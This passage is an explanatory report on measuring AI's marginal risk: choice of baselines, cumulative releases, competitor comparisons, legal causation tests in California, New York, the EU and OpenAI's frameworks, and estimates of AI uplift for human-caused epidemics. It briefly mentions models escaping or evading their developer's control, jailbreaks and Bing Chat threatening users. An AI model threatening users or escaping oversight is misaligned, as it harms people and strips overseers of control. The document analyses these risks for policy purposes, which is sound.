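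They also call their method a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If another 100 people tried because the task was easier, deaths with the assistant would rise to 400 a year and the marginal risk to 350. As with the deep fryer and the fire doors, better defences lower the marginal risk. Medical treatments that halved the deaths per successful attempt would halve it.

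"No assistant" in the first row could mean that there is no AI, or only that this company has not released its own. If a rival's assistant already gives novices a 0.15 percent chance of success, the existing risk is 150 deaths a year. The new assistant then adds only 50, although neither it nor its safeguards have changed.

### Four baselines for one model

An open model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are widely available to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of such a model as the extent to which it increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers recommended this approach to open models.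 It also lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still lack this kind of systematic comparison.

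The two comparisons in the definition can give different answers. An open model might add a great deal to what web search offers but much less to what a closed model offers. Even if the open and closed models are equally capable, their risks may differ, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several more baselines, including the AI of a past year, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. In another invented example, the annual risk of some catastrophe was 1.0 percent before AI and 1.1 percent with the AI of 2023. It rose to 1.6 percent after a developer's previous release and to 1.9 percent after a rival released a strong model. The developer's new model will bring it to 2.0 percent.

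| Baseline | Added risk | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 points | Everything that AI has added |
| The AI of 2023 | 0.9 points | Everything that AI has added since 2023 |
| The developer's previous model | 0.4 points | Everything since that release, including the rival's model |
| The rival's model | 0.1 points | Only what the new release adds |

All four figures are correct, so a claim that a model's marginal risk is small means little unless the developer names the baseline.

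Researchers who use a no-AI baseline have to reconstruct it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes doing this with historical frequencies, incident reports and expert reviews. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, comparing a situation without significant use of AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. That comparison estimates the effect of AI as a whole, so a company cannot use it to determine what its next release would change.

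A baseline fixed at a past year is easier to reconstruct and gives everyone a stable reference point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, objects in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a company that holds to the old standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second objection is a good one against comparing today's world with the whole world of 2023. It is weaker if the baseline is today's world with only the AI of 2023, because changes unrelated to AI are then on both sides of the comparison.

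### Ten small increases

If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10 percent of its level at the time, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). A risk of 1 percent a year would become about 2.6 percent, even though no single release added more than a quarter of a percentage point.

If ten successive AI releases each raise the current risk by 10 percent, a limit of 10 percent per release would allow all ten, but a limit of twice the original risk would stop the eighth.

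Alaga and Chen (2025) warn about this kind of accumulation in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Their "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, while their "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They argue that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

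The 10 percent figure for each release is illustrative, and some releases may lower the risk by helping defenders. But the arithmetic shows how much risk a rule could permit if it limited only each increase, so such a rule cannot replace a limit on the total. Someone still has to set that total limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. A company cannot keep total risk within the limit by itself, because its rivals' releases count towards the same total.

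### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. For example, a company might relax its safeguards after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, reasoning that attackers can use the rival's model anyway. Williams and colleagues argue that the company would have to establish three things before relying on this reasoning.

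The company would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. This is hard even with a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them. With a rival's model, the company may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with its own results.

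The company would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behaviour does not reveal all of them. Two different techniques may protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

Finally, the developer must show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions, and they think the third is unlikely to hold because models can have complementary strengths.

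The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw harms its own users too, so the damage grows with the number of people exposed. Similarly, if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, a second such model could roughly double the risk.

Competitive pressure may also bias the assessment. A company that overrates its rival's model or underrates its rival's safeguards gives itself a reason to spend less on its own safeguards.

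Even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest. Some companies promise to stay more protective than the rival they compare themselves with. That prevents them from repeatedly undercutting one another's safeguards, but they could still all lower their own to just above those of the least careful company.

Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. The cancer is overdetermined, as in the case of the two merging fires. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

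### An objection to the whole idea

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the blog The Real AI, thinks marginal risk has become an excuse for building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each month. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this risk acceptable.

A correct calculation of marginal risk supports his view of the laboratory. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1.99 percent a month, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 points, almost the full point it would add alone. Other people's carelessness makes one's own marginal risk small only if the same harm would probably have happened anyway.

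Krueger also estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable. A reader replied with a simple model in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first developer to build one has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe, in which case the system prevents later disasters.

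| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The first developer adds most of the risk, and the third adds about a thirtieth of the total instead of a third. Krueger agreed that his estimate was too simple but pointed out that it works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

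The reader's model also shows what goes wrong when companies assess themselves separately. Each of the three developers can take the other two as given and truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.9 points, because stopping that developer alone would reduce the risk by only that much. The three reports add up to less than 9 points, but the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent, and stopping all three developers would remove the whole risk. The marginal figure is right for a company that cannot influence its rivals, but badly misleading for a government that can regulate all of them or for companies that could reach an agreement.

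Krueger's other practical objection is that a company can satisfy a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. A release that raises the risk by 21 percent would break a limit of 15 percent, but two successive releases that each raise it by 10 percent would pass and produce the same total increase. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but it would have to cover all companies together, because ten companies that each add 1 percent a month raise the risk by about 10 percent a month.

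### Why measure differences at all?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe, because such events are rare, depend heavily on circumstances, and provide little evidence for estimating their frequency. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with rivals, but consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general because differences are easier to assess. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue similarly about AI systems that replace an existing process. They compare the new system with the old one because the correct answers needed to score either may be too expensive to obtain or may never become known.

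In the invented example of the 100 novices, the safeguarded assistant multiplies an attacker's chance of success by four, and researchers can study that ratio without knowing how many people will try. The figure of 150 deaths depends on the number of attempts, and would fall to 15 if only ten people a year tried. A comparison therefore avoids the hardest estimates only when the decision depends on the ratio. A company that has promised to keep the expected harm below a certain number of deaths still needs those estimates.

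Measuring marginal risk can also show that a safeguard achieves nothing. If every attacker can easily use an equally helpful model without safeguards, a filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop no attacks while still turning away students and vaccine researchers. It also takes staff away from measures that might work. A no-AI baseline would not show this, because it leaves out the other model. A developer therefore needs the current world as a baseline to judge what its own safeguards change, and a fixed baseline to see how far total risk has risen.

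### The transport rule

European transport regulation includes a stricter comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the state of the art (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Railway engineers can apply it by comparing the new system with an equivalent reference system, according to Global Railway Review.

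France applies a version of the rule to driverless road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2025), a guide from the French transport safety service, gives the legal text, which requires the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties to be at least equal to the existing level or that of comparable systems. The law also provides for approved outside bodies to assess the safety of these systems.

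GAMAB permits no increase in risk, so small increases cannot accumulate from one system to the next. The standard also gets stricter as the state of the art improves, whereas a standard based on the least careful AI company can only get looser as companies take less care. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

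The transport rule works best when the new system does the same job as an old one. Self-driving cars replace human drivers, and the *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes growing interest in a "positive risk balance", which requires the cars to perform statistically better than people. A general-purpose AI model has no single predecessor, and much of what it does is new. If the baseline is a world without AI, a strict reading of GAMAB would rule out any model that gave attackers even slight help, unless its defensive uses made up for the harm.

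When a system has nothing comparable to serve as a reference, French law lets its developers establish the level of safety through a specific safety study instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios involving loss of control over an AI system have no baseline without AI, so they also lack a reference. In these scenarios, the marginal risk of AI as a whole equals the total risk, and someone has to estimate it directly.

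## How do laws and company policies decide whether AI counts as a cause?

Laws and company policies on AI risk rarely put a number on AI's share of it. They use short phrases instead, such as "materially contribute" or "net new", and each phrase amounts to a test of causation. There are four main kinds:

- Under a sole-enabler test, AI counts only if nobody could have caused the harm without it.
- Under a but-for test, AI counts if this particular harm would not have happened without it, even if someone more skilled could have caused the same harm unaided.
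- Under a material-contribution test, AI counts if it played a substantial part, alongside any number of other causes.
- Under a baseline test, AI counts if it makes the harm sufficiently more likely or more severe than in a comparison situation. The answer then depends on the comparison, as it did for the model with four baselines.

### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property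 damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling these risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The law does not define "materially contribute". On a plain reading, the model can materially contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. Each of the two merging fires would probably count as materially contributing, even though neither was a but-for cause.

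Other parts of the definition narrow it a good deal. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

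The human oversight condition applies only to the second item. The definition therefore covers a terrorist who gets a model's help with a weapon, but not a hacker who closely directs a model.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the amendments to the bill. It works like a but-for test for information, because a model that repeats what anyone can read elsewhere has made little difference. Its reach will depend on the meaning of "substantially similar form". If a model assembles working instructions from facts scattered across a hundred papers, those instructions were probably not available before.

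SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, similarly excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a model covered by the bill. Those sources could have included smaller AI models outside the bill's scope. Under SB 53, the other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse an output by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

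New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed since the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, this meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by the model. A stricter test applied when a human used the model to do harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the human's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, among other conditions.

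An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that text with California's definition, including its exclusions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way. Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027.

The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. After a cyberattack, for example, a developer might blame a hospital that never updated its software. That argument is weaker under a material-contribution test than it would be if only one party could be the cause, because the model and the outdated software can both contribute materially to the same attack.

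The vague wording is easier to defend because both laws are mainly about disclosure. The test determines what a developer must assess and report, not who must compensate victims. Fines are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. The meaning of the phrase would matter much more if legislators used it to ban models or award damages.

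### Old weaknesses in the European code

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read strictly, this definition comes close to covering only risks that could not arise without AI. It might exclude hacking and epidemics, since neither is specific to AI.

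*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its safety and security chapter is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The weapons and cyber categories include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, or significantly increasing the damage they can do. Both involve comparison with a baseline, but the Code does not specify which year or technology to use as that baseline.

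Samwald and colleagues also include existing weaknesses in the assessment. They define a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Their list of possible sources includes the balance between attackers and defenders and the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect. So a company cannot dismiss a risk because badly maintained software would also be a cause. It has to treat the risk as larger when the software is worse. California's definition has no equivalent to these sources of risk.

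The rules for reporting incidents are similarly broad. A company must report when its model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, or when it thinks such a link is reasonably likely. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The report must describe the chain of events, but under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but their laws cover a narrower set of incidents.

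The Code does let companies use comparisons to reduce their duties. A company doesn't have to apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Companies also have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards in detail. It is presumed to know these for its own models, but would seldom know them for a rival's closed model. This requirement avoids one of the problems that Williams and colleagues found in comparisons between competitors, that companies know too little about one another's systems.

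### "Net new" risk at OpenAI

One of the five criteria that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses to choose which dangerous capabilities to track most closely is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not bring about the outcome using existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI says Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* influenced its criteria. The 2025 version of Meta's framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the model had to be the only thing that made the scenario possible.

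OpenAI's "net new" test is easier to meet than it sounds because it describes the outcome in more detail, including the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost. A nerve-gas attack by a government laboratory and the same attack by a novice with $10,000 therefore count as different outcomes, and the second may be net new even though the first has been possible for decades. With enough detail, almost any help to a weak attacker makes something new possible, which is the same drawback courts face when they describe a harm more precisely to make the but-for test work.

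OpenAI's thresholds for the capabilities it tracks use different baselines. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is the output of the company's own researchers in 2024. The cyber threshold has no baseline date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations, and what counts as existing will change as other companies release their models.

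Rivals' models can also affect the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A biological capability could therefore stay at "High" by the fixed 2021 standard while the required protection fell because a competitor had released a similar model.

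In 2026 OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and it uses this alongside the older *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework adopts the phrase "materially contribute" and the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The laws have therefore made the company assess much smaller disasters, with a looser causal test. For biology, OpenAI kept the comparison with the tools of 2021.

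### One old flaw, several answers

Suppose a gang with little technical skill uses an AI system to find and exploit a flaw that has been in widely used hospital software for ten years. The attack destroys $2 billion of property. Nobody had published the flaw, but a skilled team could have found it at any time.

| Test | Does AI count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely enable", read strictly | No | A skilled team could have done the same |
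| "Net new" | Probably | This gang could not have done it at this cost |
| But-for | Depends | The gang might have hired a skilled team, or another gang might have struck first |
| "Materially contribute" in California and New York | Depends | The attack must have run without meaningful human oversight |
| "Significantly lowering the barriers" in the EU Code | Yes | Unskilled attackers did what used to take experts |
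| OpenAI's "High" level for cyber | Yes, if the model can do this routinely | It automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Comparison with an equally capable rival model | Barely | The gang could have used the rival's model |

The gang's skill decides whether AI counts as a cause only under the strictest test. In California and New York, the answer depends on how closely the gang supervised the model. If its members reviewed and approved every step, the attack doesn't meet the definition, even if the model did nearly all of the work. It probably does if they gave the model one instruction and left it to run unsupervised. The damage, the flaw, and the skill the gang would have needed without AI are the same in both cases. The distinction makes sense for a law about machines acting on their own, but it is a poor measure of how much AI contributed.

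Now suppose someone published the flaw years ago, with working attack code, and the hospitals never installed the fix. The exclusion for public information would probably cover a model that only repeated the code. It might not cover a model that used the code to attack a thousand hospitals by itself, because the exclusion applies to information a model outputs, and an attack is more than that. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts help equivalent to public resources in the lowest of three cyber tiers. The second tier is for models that automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The third includes models that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. These tiers rank models by what they can do, so a model in the lowest tier could still contribute to an enormous loss if enough hospitals hadn't fixed the flaw.

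Every test in the table gives a yes or no, or at most a level, and none divides the harm among the AI developer, the software company and the hospitals. AI and the neglected software could both easily pass a material-contribution test, so a legal finding that AI contributed would not show that restricting AI was the better remedy.

### Who has to prove what?

A test of causation also needs a rule for cases where nobody knows the answer. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks relative to existing computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He noted that decades of policy already apply to computer systems, and that some past attempts to control technology, such as putting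 backdoors into encryption, failed and may even have weakened security. He also listed past warnings that were followed by little harm. For example, many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but he said far stronger models had since been in use for years with minimal effects on the threat landscape.

Casado defines marginal risk unusually, as "a new class of risk, introduced by a new technology", that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that doubled the number of successful attacks on hospitals would add a great deal of marginal risk by the usual definition, but might add none by his, because such attacks are an old class of risk. His examples also concern models from 2024 and earlier, which are far less capable than current ones.

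In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this argument and reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but object that companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before its tenth ended in an explosion.

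Ten years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a harmless technology from one that had multiplied the risk by five. In the earlier invented example, AI raised the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.4 to 2.0 percent when the weakness was open. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 96 percent at the lower risk (0.996^10) and 82 percent at the higher one (0.98^10). Casado could answer that researchers need not wait for catastrophes, because they can run controlled experiments on what AI helps people do. That is true, but outsiders need access to the models and to the companies' own results, and a disclosure rule is one way to get it.

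Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is making the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI, and a costly rule based on a mistaken threat model would do harm too. A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others proposed research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of danger as a milestone for policy. Casper and colleagues make a more useful point here, which is that it is unclear what reaching that milestone would mean. They also note that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative.

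The disagreement is narrower if the burden of proof depends on the rule. The same 2024 article argued for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. Requiring a company to publish its test results commits a government to much less than banning a model does, and the results can show whether a ban is necessary. Casado's version does not lower the burden for a reporting duty, because that too would depart from the existing rules. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a company that signs must justify why its model's risks are acceptable, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

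*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Casper and colleagues on this question. Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues concluded that evidence should include "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", drawing on historical cases, simulations and attempts to break the systems. They recommended rules that generate evidence, including disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. They took no position on any particular bill, and advised "targeted interventions" that weigh AI's benefits against its material risks. Bommasani also helped write the 2024 article, so people who want strong evidence for drastic measures can consistently support mandatory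 disclosure now.

SB 53 puts several of these recommendations into practice, and its preamble cites the report. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The causal test limits what this summary can contain. If the gang supervised its AI system throughout the $2 billion attack, the developer would generally have no duty to report it, and the summary could omit one of the clearest cases of AI exploiting an old weakness. Another state department must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

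## How much does AI add to the risk of a human-caused epidemic?

The legal tests address whether AI contributed to a harm, but not how much. Researchers have tried to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a human-caused epidemic by surveying forecasters, modelling an attack step by step, and testing whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The results differ, partly because each method covers a different part of the path from a chatbot's answer to an epidemic.

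### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates assuming that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached particular abilities.

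| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, removing AI's help lowers the risk from 1.25 to 0.3 percent, so AI's attributable fraction is 76 percent. Keeping AI's help but adding the protective measures lowers the risk to 0.4 percent, a 68 percent reduction. These percentages overlap because either change would remove some of the same risk.

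The 68 percent reduction combines the effects of measures on AI and on the older weakness, so it can't be attributed to the older weakness alone. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Major economies would also require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The combined figure is consistent with screening alone achieving nearly all of the reduction or very little of it.

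AI's 76 percent share is also uncertain. The 0.3 percent is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give attackers by then. Without any AI, the risk would probably be lower, and AI's share higher. On the other hand, the survey asked participants to imagine AI passing the virology test by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. They probably also imagined AI advancing quickly in other ways, which may explain part of the increase to 1.5 percent.

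By April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the virology test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 was now about 1.5 percent.

### Six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a narrower danger and breaks it into steps. The attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, who deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. States, larger terrorist groups and laboratory accidents are outside the model. The formula is:

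expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

In the main AI scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and it also helps people plan an attack.

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of AI in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A | People with a given level of education and enough money | None |
| L | Share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory | Rises for everyone, most steeply for people without a PhD |
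| O | Share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as screening and the police | None |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | Doubles for people without a PhD |
| E | Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | None |
| D | Deaths if it does | None |

Righetti keeps O the same even when AI helps with planning, reasoning that the people AI gets through the laboratory stage would be less capable, on average, than those who could have managed without it. They would do worse at the remaining steps, and Righetti assumes that this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

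Righetti estimates the parameters separately for three groups. Multiplying the first five together gives each group's contribution to the annual risk of an epidemic:

| Group | Number of people | Risk at baseline | Risk in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| People with a first degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 0.03% | 0.69% |
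| Others | 200 million | 0.005% | 0.21% |
| Total | | 0.15% | 1.13% |

Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from a range of values, give a risk of a human-caused epidemic of 0.15 percent at baseline and 1.0 percent with AI. AI's attributable fraction in the scenario is therefore about 85 percent.

The table also shows that most of the added risk in the AI scenario comes from people who previously could not have made a virus. At baseline, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, although science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the AI scenario, the PhDs' share falls to about a fifth, even though the risk they pose doubles.

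A large part of the increase depends on Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they knew AI could help them succeed. If AI improved only laboratory skill, the total would rise to 0.68 percent. If it only made people more willing to try, the total would be 0.19 percent. With both effects, the total would be 1.13 percent, so about 0.4 percentage points of the increase depend on the two occurring together. Three of Righetti's 11 outside reviewers thought raising R was too speculative.

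The number of people who would try is also the hardest parameter to check. Public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving ricin, a plant poison, but some of the experts Righetti consulted believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If public records miss that many would-be poisoners, they are a poor guide to how many people would try to cause an epidemic, which is much harder.

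Righetti's ranges are therefore wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent at baseline and from 0.15 to 13 percent with AI. The reviewers' medians were 0.1 percent at baseline and 0.6 percent with AI, a sixfold increase. Among the six subject experts, the medians were 0.2 and 0.6 percent, a threefold increase, so AI accounts for two thirds of the risk. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks because they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own. The five superforecasters among them had also taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which Righetti used to set some of the parameters.

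The probability of an epidemic also doesn't measure how severe it would be. In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help to identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti's estimate of the annual probability rises only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths, which are 2,000 a year at baseline, rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A test that looked only at how many more people could carry out an attack would miss most of that increase.

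The older weaknesses enter the model through O, E and D, which multiply AI's effect on the risk. If tighter screening halved O for every group, the risk in the main AI scenario would fall from 1.13 to about 0.56 percent, and AI's marginal risk from 0.98 to 0.49 percentage points. AI's attributable fraction would stay the same.

### The trial with 153 novices

Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could give an attacker only information that a search engine already would. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, disagreed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying there is a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and judged much of it speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. It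 found no immediate risk from the models of that time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that could test the sceptics' claim directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions for a set of laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

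About four of the novices with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with about five of those without (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. A gain as large as the 10 points in Righetti's scenario is therefore unlikely for these models and tasks, though Righetti's threshold refers to a complete procedure over three months.

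The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27 percent with both the internet and LLMs. The virologists, who apparently underestimated how hard their work is for beginners, were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent.

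The trial also casts doubt on the 1.5 percent forecast. LLMs of the same generation had already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, yet LLMs made no measurable difference to novices' lab work. Answering an expert's question about a failed experiment is a different skill from helping a beginner who may not notice that the experiment has failed. Months after o3 had passed the test, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3 percent for 2028, even though their broad definition of an outbreak included one that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. They were a different group and may have been more sceptical from the start. But if passing the test had been as strong a sign of danger as the first group thought, the second group's figure should have been much higher.

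After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

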